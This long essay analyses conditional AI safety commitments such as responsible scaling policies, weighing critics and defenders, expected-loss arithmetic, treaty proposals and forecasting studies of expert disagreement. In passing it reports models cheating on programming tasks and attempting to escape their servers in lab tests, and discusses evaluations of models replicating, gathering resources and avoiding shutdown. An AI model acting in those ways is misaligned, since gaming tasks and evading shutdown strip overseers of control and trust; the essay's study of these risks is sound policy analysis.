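Neither side won the argument over whether to name these commitments after scaling or pausing. Anthropic still has a Responsible Scaling Policy, while the Seoul pledge is called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a title that includes neither word.

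### A forecast or a promise

The critic also objected to METR's definition of a responsible scaling policy, arguing that a policy can't specify what a developer is able to handle safely, only what the developer believes it can handle. The hopeful participant proposed adding the word "claim" to the definition. Once a developer has published its claim, other people can argue that it isn't good enough, which would bring disagreement into the open.

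The critic also saw a tension between using a document to describe the decisions a company expects to make and using it to bind the company to those decisions. If readers treat every statement as binding, the company has good reason to commit to very little, and readers will learn little about how its leaders see the trade-offs. The critic thought this was why Anthropic had left the most important decisions for later, and would have preferred frank interviews in which someone asked the company's leaders why they were building a technology they thought might kill everyone.

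The hopeful participant thought it mostly an advantage if companies found it hard to weaken their policies. Companies could mark some sections of the same document as current policy and others as a best guess. A written policy would also give employees something to point to when they objected internally or went public.

An optimist may accept a policy as a forecast, which the company can revise as it learns more, while a pessimist accepts the same policy as a promise. They then agree on the wording but not on what the company must do, so their agreement is abstract even if the policy's thresholds are precise. Labelling each section as a forecast or a promise would help.

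The critic worried most that support for an unfinished policy would be hard to withdraw. The hopeful participant saw a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would publish tests and some specific safeguards for its fourth level within two years, provided that no model reached the third level in that time. The critic roughly agreed but worried about the other 40 percent, in which the policy would have relieved the pressure on Anthropic and Anthropic would never have published the missing part. By then, the critic feared, so many people in AI safety would depend on good relations with the companies that nobody would be able to object. The hopeful participant's answer was to withhold full endorsement until the details appeared. Both liked the idea that employees should write down in advance the conditions under which they would loudly quit, which is a conditional commitment for staff.

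In a later note, the hopeful participant was somewhat more cynical. The participant thought companies probably wouldn't pause unilaterally, so the case for voluntary policies rested on building consensus and encouraging work on safeguards. The participant also doubted that companies would commit in advance to tests that are hard to cheat, but thought they might still promise to let an outside reviewer see all the relevant evidence and make a public statement about the risk. Optimists and pessimists need even less shared theory to agree on a reviewer and what the reviewer may see than to agree on a threshold, but they would have to trust the same reviewer.

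### Whom the compromise leaves out

Siméon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, disputed Karnofsky's description of these policies as a robustly good compromise with people who disagreed with Karnofsky. Campos wrote that the policies had received strong pushback, so they were at most a compromise with people more optimistic than Karnofsky. Another commenter considered this a quibble, because Karnofsky had listed the groups he had in mind. Campos replied that one could just as well call a worldwide limit on computing power a robust compromise with everyone who disagreed, then exclude the optimists in a footnote.

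Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant people who want less caution. He thought compromising with them was the most likely way to make progress. Campos is right about the wording, but Karnofsky's reason still holds. A pessimist who wants an immediate stop can still regard conditional safeguards as better than nothing. That pessimist's decision depends on whether accepting them makes a stop less likely.

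In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky considered the danger that governments would treat the companies' policies as sufficient, and either decline to regulate or simply write those policies into law. He thought the risk was relatively low. If there were strong political support for going further, he expected politicians to see industry's existing commitments as a minimum. Without that support, he thought industry standards that included conditional pauses would still be a major benefit. California's Senate Bill 53, which holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves, is closer to the outcome he worried about than to the stricter regulation he wanted. But nobody knows whether California would have passed anything stronger if the companies had never written such policies.

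Campos also doubted the assurance that weak first versions would become stronger. He asked for an example of an industry that had raised its ambitions within five years, and pointed out that aviation had taken decades and a series of crashes to do so. Karnofsky answered that companies often revise their policies much faster than industries revise their standards. He was right about the speed, but one of Anthropic's many revisions removed its promise to pause.

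## Why many pessimists expect the threshold to be noticed too late

In the worked example, the pessimist only slightly prefers the conditional rule to permanent safeguards (21 to 24), so a small chance of a late trigger is enough to reverse that preference.

Suppose that if the trigger comes late, all 100 units of harm occur before anyone has spent anything on safeguards. If t is the chance that the trigger comes in time, the expected loss from a dangerous model is 30t + 100(1 − t). The pessimist thinks there is a 70 percent chance of such a model, so they expect to lose 70 − 49t under the conditional rule and 24 under permanent safeguards. They should prefer the conditional rule only if t is above about 94 percent.

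A conditional commitment takes effect in time only if testers detect the capability, the developer acts on the result, and the safeguards are ready or work stops until they are. If these steps are independent and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the commitment takes effect in time only about half the time. Raising that to about 94 percent would require each step to succeed 98 percent of the time.

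At 50 percent, the pessimist expects to lose 45.5. The optimist, who gives the capability a 5 percent chance, expects to lose 3.25. That is still less than the 5 they expect to lose with no rule, so lateness barely affects their choice. False alarms have similarly little effect on the pessimist's choice.

### Warning signs that people can argue away

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even after they started coughing. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than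 smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expected no equivalent for human-level AI, partly because even leading experts misjudge how close an invention is. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Impressive results don't settle how close human-level AI is either. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Yudkowsky thought people learned mostly that chess was easier to automate than they had supposed. In the passage highlighted by MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, he warned that people who wait for agreement will wait until it is "too late to help much, in the best case".

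Yudkowsky was writing about when people will agree that human-level AI is near, and a conditional commitment doesn't need that agreement. Testers also examine a model that already exists, whereas Wright and Fermi were forecasting machines that did not. One reader of the essay suggested something like the later policies. The reader argued that people respond to fire alarms because schools drilled them to, so perhaps they could choose some advance in AI beforehand and train themselves to respond to it. But the reader also wondered whether this was pointless, since people ought to be evacuating already.

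Even when a threshold is agreed in advance, people can argue about whether a test result has reached it. A developer might treat a high score as proof that the test was too easy, as people did with chess once computers played it well, and keep working while someone writes a harder one. In 2025, several developers instead added safeguards as a precaution.

One remedy is to design tests that trigger early. Paul Christiano defended the approach in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), where he put the probability that test results would move Anthropic to its third safety level before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". A commenter who had helped draft the testing method broadly agreed, but thought the details mattered. The commenter said testers should count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds one time in ten, spend about $1,000 of computing on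 each task, and first train the model on similar tasks.

Christiano thought a developer needed only a consistent standard that returned "unsafe" in more than 90 percent of unsafe cases, even if it couldn't reliably sort safe systems from unsafe ones. Another commenter thought 90 percent was too low, and added that the higher the figure, the longer any pause would have to last. In the worked example, a trigger that fires in time in 90 percent of cases leaves the pessimist with an expected loss of 25.9, slightly worse than permanent safeguards. So Christiano and the commenter were disagreeing over roughly the range in which this pessimist would change their mind.

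Christiano's estimate for Anthropic concerned only its third level. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023), Evan Hubinger explained why later levels are harder. He thought that with enough engineering, testers could reliably measure what a model could do if it tried, but nobody yet knew how to do the same for what it would try to do. Ability tests are enough as long as every model is too weak to take control from people, but once a model might be able to, its developer needs to know how it will behave.

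More frequent testing and smaller steps between models would also help. Christiano suggested that governments might limit how fast the effective computing power behind the largest models grows, which would make surprises less likely. Such a limit doesn't help with a model that improves after release, as users find better ways to train and equip it. The commenter who wanted a stricter standard worried about this for models whose developers publish the weights. Such a model could pass every test on its release date and cross the threshold a year later, when nobody can withdraw it.

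### Safeguards that take longer than the warning

An accurate warning can still come too late to use. In a late 2024 TIME article, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory argued that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 innovation behind modern language models, might allow human-level AI after a few months of training. It wanted the rules in place before then.

Some safeguards would take far longer than a few months. Christiano expected that better risk assessments and information security might take a fairly long time. He expected Anthropic's fourth level to require security against determined states, which he thought extremely difficult, and an affirmative case for the model's safety, which would require new science. Hubinger's plan deliberately left this problem unsolved. He hoped researchers would learn to read a model's internal workings well enough to rule out hidden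 aims before any model could take over. If they did not, developers would have to stop scaling until they could.

Both defences depend on the developer actually stopping. If it does, slow safeguards delay its work and cost it money but don't expose anyone to an unprotected model. Christiano argued that even an early policy like Anthropic's makes a pause more likely and creates urgency.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) looks back on the original aims and puts urgency first. He hoped that a company that had called a model unsafe without certain protections would try very hard to have them ready. He says this doesn't require an ironclad promise, only that falling short would be embarrassing. Embarrassment may well speed up the work, but if the protections aren't ready when the capability arrives, only a pause would protect people.

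Yudkowsky's 2017 essay offers a test of whether a plan to act later is serious. If people knew that aliens would land in thirty years, they would either start preparing at once or be able to produce a schedule for when to start each task. A developer could make the same kind of schedule by estimating how long each safeguard takes to develop and setting the safety margin at least that far ahead of the threshold. But the developer can't estimate how long a safeguard will take if it depends on science that nobody has done yet.

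### Harm as the first clear evidence

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, want governments to prevent harm but concede that people may respond only after they have seen harm occur. They would therefore require companies to report incidents in which AI has hurt people, so that small harms build support for rules against large ones.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that small harms will have this effect. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) with "Maybe". They don't expect damage to grow in proportion to ability, so a system well on its way to superintelligence may not cause even a small disaster. By August 2025, models had cheated on programming tasks and, in laboratory tests, had tried to escape from their servers. Each sign appeared in its least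 worrying form, in a contrived setting or a small share of runs, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reaction as a "collective shrug". They expect people to treat later escape attempts as old news until one succeeds.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and that people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used a model to make a bioweapon, AI companies could argue for building better models to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Covid-19, after which research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted even though experts could not rule out a laboratory accident as the cause of the pandemic. They concede that a small AI disaster could lead to a ban if officials had prepared one beforehand, much as American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's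 government used the September 11 attacks to argue for doing so.

A conditional commitment is also meant to prepare a response before the event. Christiano thought clearer signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before any catastrophe, and he worried much more about how people would respond to them. He thought managing a risk would be extremely difficult even after it appeared, and he attributed almost all of the danger to failure at that stage. The shrug that Yudkowsky and Soares describe supports his worry as much as theirs. But Christiano concluded that people should agree on the response now, while Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that AI development should stop now.

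### A developer that decides under pressure

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, commented on Hubinger's post that a company pausing on its own is under the same competitive pressure that made it race. That pressure discourages it from pausing and, if it does pause, from waiting long. Aguirre wanted regulators or other outsiders to make the decision, and he objected to presuming that a pause would be temporary. The pause would continue unless a developer showed these outsiders that it could proceed safely.

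Hubinger, who disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy, had argued that people who want a pause usually have some condition in mind for ending it. He thought they should ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy, since officials don't know how to respond to a vague demand. In his view, people with no such condition want a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic for now. He thought even a permanent stop would most likely come about through thresholds that no developer could meet. He also wanted governments to make the policies mandatory, so he and Aguirre agreed on more than their exchange suggests. They differed mainly on when the pause should begin, and Aguirre thought it should already have started.

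In his October 2023 critique of the policies, Campos objected to the escape clause that let a developer continue if its rivals seemed more dangerous. He called it the "white knight clause" and asked which company wouldn't consider itself the white knight. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would each claim it had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe, and Meta and Mistral would claim that open models prevent a concentration of power.

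Anthropic's later conduct supports part of this view. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued in 2026 that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because falling behind would be bad for safety. It turned a demanding security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry, but did not lower its existing protections. Competitive pressure weakened Anthropic's promises about future models, which mattered most to the pessimists. Hubinger had counted it as an advantage that companies commit more readily to restrictions on models they have not built, but for the same reason they can easily make such promises without being ready to keep them.

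Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Commenters discussed his remark under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), and one urged caution about such claims of past doubt because hindsight can distort memory.

Critics also complained that the policy's most important thresholds were missing. After the release of Claude Opus 4, Hubinger called this false. By then the policy defined fourth-level thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, and Anthropic had tested the model against both before release. But the plan for making a model safe once it reached a threshold still depended on research.

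### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Campos thought the remaining risk could still be far too high even if the trigger came in time and every safeguard was ready, and that the policies gave outsiders no way to tell whether it was.

In industries such as nuclear power, he explained, risk management starts by setting how much risk is tolerable, expressed as a probability and a severity. Engineers then look systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely each failure is, and make changes until the total risk is below the limit. US regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. Conditional commitments instead start from particular capabilities and never specify how much risk their thresholds are meant to allow.

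One early description of a bioweapon threshold was a model that could bring most people with a life-sciences degree up to the level of specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of those people could reach that level. Nobody can answer without a stated limit on the risk. He made the same complaint about Anthropic's claim that a third-level model was "unlikely" to survive on its own outside the company. The difference between one chance in ten and one in a thousand matters a great deal, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure.

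Campos had asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a third-level model would cause human extinction. Several gave figures above 1 percent, and some as high as 5 percent, given how poorly developers could measure capabilities at the time. The poll was informal, so these numbers deserve little weight, though a few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against them. He proposed a better version, in which an independent body would choose forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with a range of views and publish their estimates. They would be asked, among other things, how likely a catastrophic accident was before the fourth-level tests triggered. A good answer would replace the invented value of t in the worked example.

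Christiano conceded much of this. He thought very good policies, backed by international regulation, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but that people could reasonably complain that a private company imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction isn't acting responsibly. The commenter who wanted stricter standards expected much less from them, and after some discussion estimated a reduction by a factor of about 1.25. The commenter thought the outcome depends mostly on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe at all, and that a pause of a few years would make little difference.

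If safeguards removed only 20 percent of the harm instead of 80, the pessimist in the worked example would expect to lose 63 under a perfectly timed conditional rule, 66 with permanent safeguards and 70 with no rule, so better timing would hardly matter. Such a pessimist would want the option of not building the model, which the example leaves out. With the original safeguards and perfect timing, the pessimist would choose not to build if that meant losing less than 21 units of benefits. If the rule triggered in time in only half of cases, they would give up as much as 45.5. The optimist's corresponding limits are 1.5 and 3.25.

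### Whether to hold out for something stricter

If the trigger comes in time in half of cases, the pessimist's expected loss is 45.5, which is worse than 24 with permanent safeguards but much better than 70 with no rule. If refusing the conditional rule leads to permanent safeguards with probability q and otherwise to no rule, the expected loss from refusing is 24q + 70(1 − q). Refusing is therefore better for the pessimist only if q is above about 53 percent.

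| Chance that the trigger is in time | Expected loss under the conditional rule | Refuse only if the stricter rule's chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25.9 | 96% |
| 80% | 30.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 45.5 | 53% |
| 20% | 60.2 | 21% |

Someone who has almost no faith in the tests can therefore refuse on fairly slim hopes of something better.

These figures assume that accepting the conditional rule ends any chance of the stricter one. If a 20 percent chance survives, the expected loss from accepting falls to 41.2, and refusing makes sense only above 63 percent. If accepting doesn't reduce the stricter rule's chances, refusing never makes sense. Two pessimists who agree about the danger, the tests and the companies can still make opposite choices if they disagree about whether a weak rule leads to a strong one or takes its place.

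Christiano's support for conditional commitments depended on his belief that companies' policies would make regulation easier, by showing what was feasible and making strict precautions seem legitimate. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he believed the opposite. Hubinger argued that political influence grows with each success, and that governments find it easy to act when most companies have accepted a standard and a few have not. Campos expected companies to lobby for a weak standard. He thought officials would have trouble telling it from a strong one because the difference lay in details that nobody had quantified.

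A commenter on Campos's critique already accepted that the existing policies were insufficient and thought he had spent too long proving it. The commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether AI would advance so fast that governments would get only one chance to legislate, in which case a weak law would be a disaster. The commenter expected further chances to come in quick succession as AI became more important to the economy.

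By early 2025, one commenter on Hubinger's post thought the plan looked worse than it had in 2023. The commenter considered it unlikely that 80 percent of companies would adopt reasonable policies soon, and doubted that the United States would enforce them through lasting regulation even if they did. The commenter still found voluntary policies useful but did not consider them "pauses done right", though policies under international regulation might roughly qualify. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

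In 2026 a defender and a critic of conditional policies argued over what the intervening years had shown. The defender admitted that political will to slow AI had fallen well short of what many supporters had hoped for, and that some of the project's founding hopes now looked untenable. But the defender thought immediate pauses had fared even worse, and that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have sacrificed useful safety research for almost no reduction in risk. The critic didn't think 2023 had been the ideal time either, and would have preferred to stop at about the level of capability expected in early 2027. Since nobody was close to coordinating a stop by then, the critic now favoured one as soon as possible. The critic complained that evaluations and company policies had taken effort away from persuading politicians of the danger and from measures such as liability or limits on data centres.

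Opinions about the stricter option can also shift. The commenter who doubted Christiano's tenfold reduction had once forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from about 60 percent to about 50. In March 2026 the commenter added a note withdrawing that forecast.

### Giving the trigger to governments

The Existential Risk Observatory's article in TIME proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would take the decision to stop away from companies. Member countries, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once public AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control. Each country would have its own interest in checking that the others complied. The proposal also had something for optimists. The nonprofit considered all AI at the time far below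 the danger level, so nobody would have to stop training yet.

Scholefield and colleagues developed the idea in 2025, and their version starts supervision earlier. It would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever the model could do. The institutes would test the model during development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited firms audited the developer's security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to ensure that development paused. Inspectors would look for hidden projects by tracking chip shipments, monitoring data centres' power use and visiting sites.

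This version also shifts the burden of proof, since an institute must be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Development would therefore stop when the evidence is unclear, which would make late triggers rarer but false alarms more common.

The treaty's judges would still have to rely on imperfect tests. Scholefield and colleagues call model testing an immature science and quote the British institute's own statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Competitive pressure would also remain. Scholefield and colleagues warn that rivalry could lead states to neglect safety too, and under the treaty those same states would be responsible for enforcing a pause.

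The 2024 article also suggested a numerical limit. A developer could continue with a general-purpose model if it showed that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 percent a year, which the article presented as the safety threshold for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites a looser American goal of keeping the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 0.01 percent a year. Campos thought that engineers could support such figures for a nuclear plant because they understand how it works and fails, but that nobody could do so for an advanced AI model. If the institutes insisted on such proof before anyone knew how to provide it, they would have to halt every general-purpose model they reviewed. Optimists who had signed because development could continue for the time being would then face an immediate pause.

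## Forecasting studies that asked whether evidence would bring the two sides together

Even accurate tests may not settle as much of the argument as METR and Karnofsky hoped, because two people who start far apart can both respond sensibly to the same result and end up further apart.

### How far one result should move two people

Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and an optimist thinks the chance is 0.1 percent. A test then gives an alarming result that both agree is five times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each should multiply their odds by five. The pessimist's odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56 percent, and the optimist's rise from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5 percent. Both have revised their estimates correctly, but the gap between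 them has grown from about 20 percentage points to 55.

More results of the same strength would eventually bring them together, as long as each was independent of the others.

| Alarming results so far | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.5% | 55.1 |
| 3 | 96.9% | 11.1% | 85.8 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 75.8% | 24.1 |
| 6 | 99.97% | 94.0% | 6.0 |

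Six independent results are hard to get. Ten tests of one model by one company may all share the same flaw, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single test.

Reassuring evidence narrows the gap much faster. If a result is five times as likely when no catastrophe is coming as when one is, the pessimist's estimate falls to about 4.8 percent and the optimist's to 0.02 percent, less than 5 points apart. The pessimist accounts for almost all of the movement because the optimist's estimate was already close to zero.

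In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who keep seeing the same evidence will eventually make the same predictions about what comes next. Their opinions can differ at the start, as long as neither rules out anything the other considers possible. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, which is a problem when the predictions are about a catastrophe that could happen before the evidence arrives.

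Evidence can also fail to bring people together if they disagree about what it means. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz studied two people who watch an endless series of signals but are unsure how reliable the signals are. Any pattern could have more than one explanation, and each person favours the one that fits their earlier views about the signals. They can keep disagreeing forever, in some cases even if they began with only slight doubts about reliability. For example, if model after model passes a test of dangerous abilities, a pessimist may conclude that the models are dangerous and an optimist that the test is easy. In the calculation above, an optimist who thinks an alarming result is equally likely either way multiplies their odds by one and stays at 0.1 percent.

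### Eight weeks of argument

The closest test of this with real people is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Most of the researchers worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, and neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had too little time to absorb the arguments.

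The new study gave the two sides more time, running for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the risk of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalist researchers. Recruitment of the concerned group started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for evidence that might change their minds.

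The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so deep that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 percent among the concerned participants. Views within each group still varied widely at the end, from 0.0001 to 2 percent among the sceptics and from 2.4 to 55 percent among the concerned participants.

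The discussions caused little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. In a survey at the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group used, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well.

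Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* disagreed about what the deadlock meant. One suggested that concerned participants had to rely on long theoretical arguments because they were predicting a break with history, while sceptics could point out that nothing similar had ever happened. Another accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side. This commenter wrote that if an argument barely changes the views of intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record, that is strong evidence that the argument isn't good enough.

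That inference is weaker if the forecasters' record doesn't extend to AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'. This is a reason not to treat the sceptics' low estimates as the safe default, though it doesn't show that the concerned group is right about extinction.

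### What the sceptics already accepted

Most of these sceptics expected very capable AI to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The two groups differed on what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics also emphasised how hard it would be to kill everyone, and expected people to respond to danger before it got that far.

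The sceptics in this study therefore had doubts partly about timing, like the optimists METR had in mind, and partly about harm. Many of them already expected very capable models eventually, so a test showing that a model was very capable would only confirm what they expected.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and very low human well-being. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one of these at 30 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 percent.

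Some sceptics also thought the gap mattered less for policy than it seemed. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity should produce the same response as a 25 percent chance, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Someone who thinks this way could support a conditional commitment without becoming more pessimistic. The researchers never asked the two groups to agree on a rule, so the study can't show how many would have.

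### Questions that might narrow the gap by 2030

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers might change people's estimates. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and calculated how much of each pair's disagreement the answer to each question should remove on average. The figures below are for the median pair, and a negative number means the pair should expect to disagree more.

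| Event by 2030 | Expected reduction in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Evaluators find that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 5.4% |
| A robot can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions | 2.8% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.1% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2.0% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 1.6% |
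| An AI writes and deploys better AI software without being asked | 1.6% |
| The computing needed for top performance in a field falls 100-fold within a month | 1.4% |
| The US implements at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | −7.1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | −10.3% |

No single answer would do much to narrow the gap between the two groups, and some could widen it. If safety researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall from 25 percent to 6 percent. But both groups thought this unlikely, and if it didn't happen, that estimate would rise. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change either way. Each group gave most weight to people whose reasoning it already trusted. For the sceptics, superforecasters changing their minds would be among the most informative events.

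Whether the US government would require tests before developers deploy AI systems made no difference to the median participant's forecast in either group. Most participants seem to have treated each event as a clue about what the world would be like in 2030, and they could infer little about that from a testing law. Their answers don't necessarily mean they thought such tests were useless.

People with very low estimates also can't consistently expect to be convinced. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance to later holding an estimate above 1 percent, because that chance alone would justify an estimate above 0.1 percent today. So a sceptic who says a test probably won't change their mind may just be reasoning consistently.

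### The replication question

The question expected to reduce the disagreement most was whether METR, or a project like it, would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own. Some defenders of conditional pauses had proposed a similar threshold in 2023, so the question is a fair test of whether such a trigger would also settle the argument.

The worked example in the study uses two participants with the aliases Blake, a sceptic at 0.2 percent, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9 percent. If evaluators find the ability, Yael goes up to 30.5 percent and Blake to only 0.22 percent, so the gap widens from 22.7 points to 30.3. If they don't, Yael drops to 19.4 percent, Blake barely moves, and the gap narrows to 19.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's views into a 22 percent chance that the answer would be yes, and reported an expected gap of 21.5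 points. (A simple average of the two gaps with those weights gives about 21.7.)

Even this small improvement depends on whose odds are used. Yael put the chance of a yes at 31.5 percent, and at those odds the average gap stays at 22.7 points. Blake put it at 15 percent, which lowers the average gap to about 20.9. The expected convergence therefore comes from the possibility that Yael overestimates the chance that the ability will appear. Across the whole study, most of the convergence on this question would also come from concerned participants becoming less worried if evaluators did not find the ability.

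A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, but the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1 percent chance. The median concerned participant would stay at 25 percent, though the concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some would worry more because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, while others would worry less because good evaluators had caught the ability in time. One thought the two effects might balance out.

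The deadline has not passed, and no one appears to have published a ruling that the question has already resolved to yes. It would resolve to yes only if evaluators concluded that leading models can make workable plans to copy themselves, gather the resources they need, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The models would have to show these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation. Separate tests of copying files or renting servers would be enough only if an evaluator drew the full conclusion from them.

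The wording is also open to dispute. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong asked what avoiding deactivation would involve. It could mean that when someone shuts down one copy, the others start a replacement, or that the model breaks into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder. James, one of the sceptics, objected that models might only barely have the three abilities, and that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. If evaluators announced a yes, sceptics could argue that it was a weak one, much as the model by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz would predict.

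### What twenty-two people can't show

The organisers chose these participants because they disagreed strongly and could explain why, so their medians don't represent the views of AI researchers, officials or the public. Replacing one or two people could also have changed a median taken from only eleven. The sceptics were unusually patient, and people who oppose AI rules because they want to win a race with China, or because they run an AI company, might respond to evidence differently.

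The study had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debates, so the effects of eight weeks of argument and of GPT-4 can't be separated. The ranking of cruxes is also uncertain because there were so many questions and so few participants. Rosenberg and colleagues found that many questions were not reliably better than others, though the result for the replication question was fairly robust.

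Participants' answers could also change with how long they spent on a question. One question was about two AI disasters, the second larger. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise their estimated risk of existential catastrophe to 37 percent. When participants spent about an hour on a similar version, the median was 17 percent, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about warning shots seem reasonable if even people who study AI risk can't agree on whether a disaster should make them more worried.

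The researchers asked about each crux separately, so the study also can't show the combined effect of several surprises. Together, many questions could reduce the disagreement by much more than the 5 percent from one question. In the Bayesian example, the optimist hardly moved after one alarming result but changed their mind after five.

### A risk forecast for biological weapons

Biological weapons are easier to study because forecasters can estimate the risk for a single year. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if language models reached several stated capabilities, including matching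 a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. With strong safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell back close to 0.3 percent.

These answers resemble a conditional commitment expressed in numbers, because the experts agreed in advance on how much a capability would increase the risk and how much safeguards would reduce it. Most of them expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk had increased years earlier than most of them expected.

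A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates to match. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result. The median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent, although the definition now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, so this doesn't show that anyone contradicted an earlier answer. Some forecasters may not have known about the virology result, or doubted that success on a test would translate into laboratory work. But anyone who used the earlier conditional forecast to predict later opinion would have expected a figure well above 0.3 percent.

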